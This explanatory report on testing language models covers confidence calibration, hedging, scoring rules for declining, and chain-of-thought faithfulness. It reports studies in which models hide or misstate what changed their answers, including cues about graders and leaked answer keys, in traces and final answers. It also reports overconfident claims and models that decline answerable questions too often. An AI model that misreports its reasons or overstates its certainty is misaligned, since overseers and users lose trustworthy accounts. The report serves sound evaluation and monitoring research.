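| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, revised |
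|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 40 | 47% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 45 | 43% | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 56 | 48% | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 56 | 36% | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 73 | 29% | 63 |

These models' errors fell by seven to ten percentage points. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28 points. The correction may slightly favour the models, because the reviewers used answers from leading models as one clue to which questions were faulty, although experts made the final decisions. The remaining errors are still large, and the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, was far from the best calibrated.

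Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its stated confidences fell between 90% and 100%, which left little room to signal doubt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range. It was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

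A tester can also ask for a forecast and wait for the outcome. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated a probability for each and then attempted them all. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 that already had a solution or had a faulty formulation. Of the other 87, the model solved 9:

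| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The average forecast was 62% and the success rate was 10%. The Brier score was 0.351, whereas forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10% every time about 0.09. The way the conjectures were selected probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model considers promising will include many that it overrates.

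The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing what to work on. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. This advantage is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely related problems.

*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, also found that models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Human experts were better at identifying which results the models would predict correctly. The questions therefore contained signs of how predictable the results were that the models' confidence did not reflect.

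### How the scores can mislead

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a model states 81% on 50 questions and gets all of them right, and states 89% on another 50 and gets 35 right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall into the bin from 80% to 90%. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins, each with a gap of 19 points between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE is 0.19.

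Using more bins isn't always better, because bins with few answers add noise. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and a small test makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Two ECE values are comparable only if the tests used the same bins and similar numbers of answers.

Models also tend to state their confidence in round numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a whole dataset, and that more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%. When so many answers share a value, a user may be unable to set a threshold that discards the least confident 20%.

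Such ties can change which method looks best. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored each method with a curve that shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a tester rejects more and more of the least confident ones. Where many answers tie, the curve has a gap, which the tester can bridge with a straight line or a step. The method based on agreement among repeated answers ranked best with one choice and worst with the other. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the step, which doesn't depend on the tester being able to split the tied answers sensibly.

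They also recommend averaging the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. For example, if the model would write 95 with a probability of 0.6, 90 with 0.3 and 85 with 0.1, its confidence becomes 92.5%. This breaks many ties without extra calls, but not every service provides token probabilities.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. Xia and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence in seven ways. They varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage), the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and whether the model chose a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". For one GPT-4o answer, the confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. This was an extreme case, but on average stated confidence was more sensitive to rewording than the other four methods they tested.

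Small changes to the requested format can affect the numbers a model gives. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models probability problems with known answers and asked for several estimates of each. Asking for a weight with each estimate raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights in the average, rather than ignoring them, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The estimates were probabilities of events, not confidence in an answer, but models write both as numbers in text. A tester should therefore use several wordings and report the spread, since a single wording may raise one model's score and lower another's.

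Good calibration on one mix of topics may not carry over to another. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question and gets 95% of mathematics questions and 65% of law questions right. It is perfectly calibrated on a test split evenly between the two subjects, but a lawyer who relied on that result would trust the model too much. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, confidence separated right from wrong answers better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. The tester should report scores by topic and include the topics that users will ask about.

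### Correcting confidence and training for it

The easiest correction, Platt scaling, leaves the model unchanged. The tester uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit two numbers that convert the model's raw confidence into a better-calibrated one. Xia and colleagues found that it did well on both the Brier score and AUROC. In the ovary example, however, it gave all three versions of the right answer confidences between 0.62 and 0.70, and the wrong answer 0.69. It moved the confidences close to the average, much like Model B.

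Training can change the confidence a model states, but a poorly chosen reward can teach it to overstate that confidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and loses reward in proportion to the distance between its stated confidence c and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Its expected loss is 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c = 0.7 − 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 1, so the reward would teach it to claim certainty. A proper scoring rule avoids this. RewardingDoubt, one of the methods Li and colleagues compare, uses such a rule, based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result.

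Li and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by calculating a target confidence for each question before training. They collect ten answers and start with the share that is correct. They raise the target slightly if the wrong answers differ from one another, because no single wrong answer is then a strong alternative to the right one. If seven of the ten answers are correct, the target is 70% when the other three are identical and about 74% when they all differ. During training, the model earns more reward the closer its stated confidence is to the target, plus a bonus for a correct answer.

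They trained two older open models on trivia and common-sense questions. On new questions of the same kinds, the results were:

| Training | Llama 3 8B: ECE | Llama 3 8B: AUROC | Mistral 7B: ECE | Mistral 7B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for confidence | 0.265 | 0.594 | 0.273 | 0.610 |
| RewardingDoubt | 0.098 | 0.621 | 0.153 | 0.627 |
| Share of correct answers as the target | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.148 | 0.702 |
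| Adjusted target | 0.075 | 0.642 | 0.078 | 0.727 |

Accuracy stayed at about 70% throughout. The adjusted target worked best, although it is oddly set at 25% rather than 0 when all ten answers are wrong and identical. Li and colleagues argue that such a model firmly believes its mistake. But a user wants to know the chance that the answer is right, so training on this target rewards too high a confidence when all ten answers share the same mistake.

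The gains extended beyond the training topics. Across six sets of questions, including four on subjects not used in training, such as science and sport, average ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 and AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673. An AUROC of 0.673 is still modest, so most of the improvement was in calibration rather than discrimination.

A model could achieve much of that improvement just by learning to state about 70% confidence for every answer. This would work on any new topic where it gets about 70% right, but on a topic where it gets 30% right, the same habit would produce an ECE of 0.40. To find out whether a model has learned to judge its answers or only to lower its confidence, a tester should include topics where it is much more or less accurate than it was in training.

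## Testing hedged wording and declining to answer

People rarely ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. They judge how reliable an answer is from words such as "probably", or from the lack of them. If the patient from the first section reads "Your risk is 33%", she will take the figure as settled, even if the model would have said 17% on the next attempt. A tester can check for this mismatch by comparing the doubt a sentence conveys with the model's internal uncertainty, which researchers usually measure by how much repeated answers disagree.

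### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, use a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. It splits a response into separate claims and scores the decisiveness of each, from 0 to 1, by how certain the wording sounds. The tested model then answers the same question 20 more times. For each claim, the judge gives 1 to every new answer that supports it, 0 to every one that contradicts it and 0.5 to the rest. The average is the model's confidence in the claim. For a response with N claims, the match between wording and confidence is

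M = 1 − (1/N) · Σₙ |decₙ − confₙ|

Suppose the model writes "You have 16 points, so your risk is 33%", and both claims have a decisiveness of 1. If 18 of the 20 new answers support the 16 points and 12 support the 33%, and the others contradict them, the confidences are 0.9 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.4, so M is 0.75. If "probably 33%" has a decisiveness of 0.7, adding "probably" raises M to 0.9.

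Researchers call this match faithful calibration. It has nothing to do with whether a reasoning trace is faithful, and it also differs from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with the share of right answers. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.95 on every question | 0.70 on every question |
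| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.95 on every question | 1.00 on 50 questions, 0.40 on the other 50 |
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Average gap between wording and agreement | 0 | 0.30 |
| Gap between wording and share of right answers | 0.35 | 0 |

Model A's wording matches its internal uncertainty perfectly, but the model repeats its mistakes, so anyone who believes it will be far too sure. Model B is well calibrated on average, but it always says "probably", so readers can't tell which of its answers change from one attempt to the next.

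### What MetaFaith found

If a model gives nearly the same answer every time on most questions, it can get a high average M by always sounding certain. Liu and colleagues therefore sort the responses into ten confidence bands and weight the bands equally. A model that always sounds fully certain then scores about 0.5, because its gap ranges from 0 at full confidence to 1 at no confidence.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on ten sets of questions about facts, science, mathematics and common sense. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed widely. Four simple prompts that asked for uncertainty helped somewhat. With the best prompt for each model and dataset, average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, but these are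 slightly inflated because the researchers picked the prompts by their scores.

The scale has an odd property, though. A model that conveyed a decisiveness of d in every sentence would score

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2

At d = 0.5 this is 0.75. A model could therefore beat all of these averages by wording every claim as if it were 50% likely, which wouldn't help the reader tell which claims to trust. Measuring the correlation between decisiveness and confidence would reveal this. Across datasets, Liu and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation in only 2 of the 16 models.

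MetaFaith is also the name of their remedy. A language model writes a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation. In the most successful version, the prompt describes the tested model as good at sensing what it does and doesn't know, and gives examples of hedged language. On one set of factual questions, the scores were:

| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | With examples of hedging | With examples and the description |
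|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples of hedging alone produced between half and about three quarters of the gain. Accuracy hardly changed, and human raters preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. But no score in the table exceeds 0.75, so we can't tell from them whether the models hedged in the right places or just became vaguer everywhere.

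### Reasoning models

Measuring a model's confidence by repeating the whole answer works poorly when the model writes long reasoning traces, because two traces rarely contain the same steps. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) keep the trace up to a given step and have the model continue from there ten times. They take the share of continuations consistent with the original step as the model's confidence in that step. They do this for at most 20 steps per trace and compare the confidence in each step with how decisive the step sounds. They also measure confidence from token probabilities, and from token probabilities combined with the network's internal states.

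The study covers seven models and five sets of questions of varying difficulty. An 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.66 and QwQ-32B averaged 0.67 with repeated continuations, and both averaged between 0.73 and 0.78 with the other measures. These scores aren't comparable with the lower MetaFaith scores, because Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model shows. If that range were 0.5 to 1, a model with a constant decisiveness of 0.75 would score about 0.88.

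MetaFaith's prompts did not carry over. They improved the reasoning models' accuracy but changed the match by roughly zero under all three measures.

Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning traces and found that the trained version's wording matched its internal confidence less well. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the text fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence, as measured from internal states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The match between the two fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained model wrote more hesitation and self-correction without becoming less certain internally. Some of this hesitation may be harmless, since a phrase such as "wait, let me check" can start a useful check without expressing doubt about the answer, and many users read only the final answer.

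Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, after testing six reasoning models on six datasets. Both results can be true, because Yoon and colleagues examined whether a model's confidence shows when it might be wrong, and a model can improve at that while the wording of its trace becomes a less accurate reflection of its internal uncertainty.

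### Stated scores and internal probabilities

A numerical confidence score is easier to compare with a model's internal probability than a hedged sentence is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. On eight tasks with fixed options, they compared this score with the token probability of the chosen option.

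Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. Averaging both measures within each combination of task, model and prompt raised the correlation to 0.48. A tester who compares only averages could therefore conclude that the scores are informative, although they provide little information about any particular answer.

Many models give nearly every answer a score close to the top of the scale. The assistant versions' scores correlated slightly better than the base models' (0.17 against 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance), but they were further from the models' success rates. Adding criticism, approval or an irrelevant remark to the prompt raised the stated scores and weakened their link with the internal probabilities. Telling the models to reflect those probabilities in their scores made no significant difference.

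Weak scores can still be somewhat useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and took the most frequent answer, which was right 73% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% when the model also gave scores and each answer counted in proportion to its score. Part of the gain may come from the changed prompt, because the model gave no scores in the simple vote.

### Is disagreement a good measure of uncertainty?

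All the tests of hedged wording depend on how they measure internal uncertainty, and disagreement among repeated answers is an imperfect measure. In the sampling test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o could describe the 70/30 target but always answered A, so its repeated answers would suggest complete certainty. If the model had written "probably A", a test based on agreement would have penalized the answer as too cautious.

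Liu and colleagues collected the answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable wordings instead of drawing answers at random. The share of those 20 answers that agree is therefore not an estimate of how likely the model is to give that answer. They also chose agreement as their measure partly because other measures had matched the wording poorly in early trials, and this choice probably makes the models look better.

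Gani and colleagues show that results can depend heavily on how confidence is measured. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated continuations. They suggest that models may have no single internal uncertainty to express in words. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model's wording misrepresents its uncertainty. The finding that the prompts failed is better supported, because it held under all three measures.

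The decisiveness scores also contain errors. Scores from Liu and colleagues' judge correlated with human ratings at about 0.67. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of hedged sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5, given an earlier prompt for scoring decisiveness, typically missed these ratings by about 17 points, while a small model trained on human ratings missed by about 7. The real disagreement is probably larger, because the researchers had discarded ratings far from the average. With errors this large, a difference of a few hundredths between two models' match scores is weak evidence that the models differ.

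### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

When a model is very uncertain, the most useful reply may be "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that confident false answers begin in pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it only once has little to learn from. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to decline these questions, but accuracy scoring discourages this because even an unlikely guess scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who select models by their benchmark results will therefore tend to select models that guess.

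The argument has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves what a model that maximises its score should do, but does not measure how much of today's guessing comes from benchmark scoring rather than from other causes, such as users preferring confident answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that makes declining worthwhile. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t and states it in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with a probability p of being right is then worth giving if

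p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t and simplifying gives p > t, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 points from guessing under accuracy scoring, but 0.6 − 0.4 · 3 = −0.6 under this rule:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing at 60% |
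|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A tester who used 2 would reward answering whenever the chance of being right is above 67%, instead of 75%.

The tester can repeat the questions with different thresholds to see whether the model changes how often it answers. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions at t = 0.5 and gets 60 right, for a score of 60 − 20 = 40. At t = 0.9, it should decline more often. If it gives the same 80 answers, it scores 60 − 20 · 9 = −120. The model doesn't need to state its confidence, because its decision to answer shows whether it treats its chance of being right as high enough.

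The rule still gives no credit for hedging. If the figure is wrong, it penalizes "possibly 33%" as much as "definitely 33%", although the hedged answer is less likely to mislead the patient. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is incomplete.

### Factual questions with the option to decline

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, asks short factual questions and marks each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed wrong answer keys and near-duplicates, balanced the topics and kept 1,000 questions. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6. This score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. For C right answers and A attempts on N questions, it comes to

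F1 = 2C / (N + A)

Declining to answer helps a model's F1 score less than one might expect. A model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 refusals scores 80/160, or 50%. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 50 wrong has the same score. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 55.6% gains by guessing when that chance is above 28%.

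*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another test of this kind, with questions that reflect what many users want to know. Every answer must be supported by Wikipedia, so a model that gets a question wrong has probably failed to recall a fact that was in its training data. But the developers kept only questions that were difficult for models, so the error rate will be higher than in ordinary use.

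Artificial Analysis (2025) runs a larger test, AA-Omniscience. The test has 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

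The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The model therefore got about 40% of all questions wrong, which is 88% of the 46% it didn't answer correctly. The paper describes the rate as the wrong share of all answers, but that can't be right because the two figures would add up to 142%.

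The published figures are enough to work out how often several models were right, wrong or silent. The last column applies a cost of 3 points per wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Score with a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | −108 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
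| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | −11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | −5 |

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The two rank equally on accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Penalizing wrong answers reverses the accuracy ranking of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose figures Artificial Analysis published in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 was right slightly more often, but also wrong 15 percentage points more often, because it rarely declined to answer.

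Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 with an index of 13, only four of 40 models scored above zero. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The third most accurate configuration scored 65%, and Astra ranked below it on accuracy, so Astra answered at most about 21% of questions incorrectly.

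Even so, every model in the table has a negative score when a wrong answer loses 3 points. This recalculation is somewhat unfair, since the models might have declined more often if they had been told about the larger penalty. But it shows that an index of 43 does not guarantee reliability where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

### The cost of declining too often

A low hallucination rate does not always mean that a model performs well. The lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0% and an index of 0, and that index would have matched or beaten those of 36 of the 40 models in November 2025. A model with a higher rate can also make fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.1's figures imply a rate of about 73%, compared with 64% for Grok 4, but it gave far fewer wrong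 answers because it answered more questions correctly. Testers should therefore report the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

A refusal does less harm when the user can get the answer from another source. *AA-Omniscience* classes Claude 4.5 Haiku as a model with less knowledge but higher reliability, and suggests that such models may suit systems that can pass a question on to a search tool. If the model refuses to answer a patient who has nobody else to ask, the patient gets no answer.

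To find out whether a model declines too often, the tester can repeat the declined questions without the option to decline. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and declining scores 0. If a model declined 23 questions and gets 15 of them right when it has to answer, declining lowered its score by 15 − 8 = 7 points. If it gets only 5 right, declining raised its score by 18 − 5 = 13 points.

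In the test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 got 75% right among facts it claimed not to know. Under the same scoring, declining all of those questions would have earned it half a point less per question than answering them at t = 0.5, and the same score at t = 0.75. GPT-5 might have done worse if it had needed to produce the values unaided.

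## Testing whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

In the first section's example, a neighbour's guess moved the estimate of the patient's risk to 50%, but the trace didn't mention the guess. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant a similar influence themselves, so they know what a faithful trace would mention.

### The planted-cue experiment

Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions with four options each. One is the patient's question, with the options 4%, 17%, 33% and 50%.

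1. The tester asks every question and records the answers. For the patient, the model picks 33%.
2. The tester chooses one of the other options at random and asks again in a new conversation, adding a cue towards that option, such as "A professor of medicine thinks it is 50%".
3. The tester keeps the questions where the answer moved to the cued option.
4. For each of these, a person or a second model reads the trace and records whether it mentions the cue.

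Say 200 answers move to the cued option and 50 of their traces mention the cue. The raw mention rate is 25%. But some answers would have changed between runs even without a cue. The cue gives the model no reason to move to the two options that are neither its original answer nor the cued one, so moves to those two show how often answers change by chance. If 40 answers moved there, that is 20 per option, and about 20 of the 200 moves to the cued option were probably chance too. That leaves 180 answers that the cue changed, and 50 out of 180 is 28%. With k options, m moves to the cued option and o moves to the others, the corrected rate is

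mentions / (m − o/(k − 2))

The correction assumes that none of the 20 traces whose answers changed by chance mention the cue. But a trace can mention a cue that had no effect, for instance to dismiss it. If all 20 did, only 30 of the 50 mentions would belong to the 180 answers that the cue changed, and the rate would be 17%. The rate is therefore between 17% and 28%.

### Mention rates from 2023 to 2026

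In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues planted patterns in the prompt, such as worked examples whose answer was always A. The patterns influenced the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons when they wrote out their reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models with six kinds of planted cue. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the cue tended to be longer, so length does not indicate completeness. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made a model rely on cues more often, but the model mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

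Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the trace acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably do better. The last column shows what a second method of judging found:

| Cue | Answers changed | Mention rate, Claude as judge | Mention rate, key phrases and three judges |
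|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag attached to the question contains it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young counted every move to the cued option as an effect of the cue, though some may have happened by chance. This matters most for cues that rarely change the answer. The supposed earlier answer changed only 650 of 5,976 answers, or 11%. If 150 of those changes were due to chance and their traces didn't mention the cue, excluding them would raise the rate in the first row from 36% to 46%. Excluding 150 such changes from the last row would raise its rate only from 79% to 83%. Chance could therefore explain part of the gap between the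 cues, but probably not all of it.

DeepSeek-R1's mention rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in 2025. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, that the judge counted more statements as acknowledgments, and that the service may have updated the model. A mention rate therefore applies to one model with particular cues and a particular judge, and quoting it as a fixed property of the model is misleading.

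Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the cue. A keyword search found references to it in about 88% of traces but only 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of what is in the trace, so the gap alone does not show that a model is hiding anything.

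### Cues that arrive through tools

The cues in these tests came with the question. An assistant that can use tools also reads emails, notes and web pages, and any of these can influence its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, which compares cues in the user's message with cues in tool results. It has 5,000 samples with a cue and 100 without one. In one scenario, the user asks about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The same text appears in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. It either summarises the user's views or provides raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

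Gema and colleagues require more than a mention. The trace has to state the decision to adapt the answer to the user's views, because a trace can name those views once and then argue for them without ever saying why. If F is the share of answers that follow the user's views and V is the share of those whose traces state the decision, then the share of all cued samples with an unstated adaptation is

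U = F · (1 − V)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of their traces state the decision, U is 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.30.

All 15 open models, with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often for summaries than for raw material. The difference in V between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Unstated adaptation was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for tool cues.

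These figures probably include many chance matches. The two opposing views appear equally often as cues, so a model that always took a side but ignored the cue would still match it about half the time. On average, 43% to 58% of answers matched the cue, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue, but a model that takes a position once the cue is present may do so for other reasons. Answers matched the cue least often when it was raw material from a tool, which is also where V was lowest. If tool cues have less effect, a larger share of those matches are due to chance, and the traces behind chance matches have no influence from the cue to report. Part of the gap in V between messages and tools could therefore come from chance. A tester could estimate that part by counting answers that took the side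 opposite to the cue.

Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source did not reliably close the gap, which narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On the three Qwen 3.5 models, the narrowing was not much of an improvement, because it came mainly from more unstated adaptation to cues in the user's message. More reasoning effort reduced unstated adaptation in both GPT-OSS models but made no clear difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

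### Free-form questions and BonaFide

Chance matches are less of a problem when the model has to write its own answer, since it is unlikely to give a particular wrong name or date by accident. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva use such questions in BonaFide, a benchmark they introduced in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026) to test methods that are supposed to detect unfaithful traces.

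Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used a part of BonaFide in which every question comes with a misleading cue, such as a fake error message or security audit, and every answer follows the cue. A reasoning trace counts as faithful if the model acknowledges relying on the cue, and as unfaithful if the model leaves the cue out or invents another source for its answer. Of 1,016 traces from ten models, 889 (87.5%) were unfaithful. This rate depends on the models, questions and cues in the collection, so it does not estimate how often models in general leave out such cues.

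### Which questions remain after filtering

A mention rate is calculated only from the questions where the cue changed the answer. The model was likely already unsure about these questions, and they differ between models. In Young's test, the cues changed 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers on average but only 20% of MiniMax-M2.5's, so comparing their mention rates means comparing the models on different questions.

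One remedy is to report unmentioned influence as a share of all cued questions, as FACE-Eval does with U. A model that follows 5% of cues and mentions 30% of those it follows has an unmentioned influence of 3.5%. A model that follows 50% of cues and mentions 80% of those has an unmentioned influence of 10%, so it gives a false account of its reasons more often despite its higher mention rate.

The share of traces that don't mention a cue has to be measured only among the answers that the cue changed. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the share of answers that a cue changed by the share of all traces that don't mention it. Suppose a cue changes 20 of 100 answers, and the model mentions it in the other 80 cases but in none of those 20. The product is 0.2 · 0.2 = 4%, but the cue changed the answer without being mentioned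 in 20% of cases.

### Separating real effects from chance

Subtracting the average number of chance changes corrects the overall rate, but it doesn't show which questions the cue affected. For that, the tester has to ask each question many times. If a model gives the cued answer in 6 of 30 runs without the cue and 15 of 30 runs with it, the cue raised the rate by 30 percentage points, from 20% to 50%. So at least 60% (0.3/0.5) of the cued answers in the second set of runs are due to the cue, though the tester still can't tell which ones.

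If the cue has no effect, about half of the questions will still show a positive difference by chance, so keeping every question with a positive difference would include false positives. Requiring a large difference removes most of them, but those that remain show exaggerated effects, because a question without a real effect passes only if its runs happen to be very lopsided.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe OpenAI's solution, cross-fit filtering, which uses separate runs to select a question and to measure the effect. Of the 30 runs with the cue and the 30 without it, 18 of each go into a selection set and 12 into a measurement set. A question passes if the effect in the selection set is more than 1.96 times its standard error:

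p₁ − p₀ > 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the cued answer with and without the cue, and n is 18. The tester then measures the effect in the other 12 runs, so a lucky result in the selection set cannot inflate it. A little bias remains, because Guan and colleagues also drop a question if its effect in the measurement set is zero or negative.

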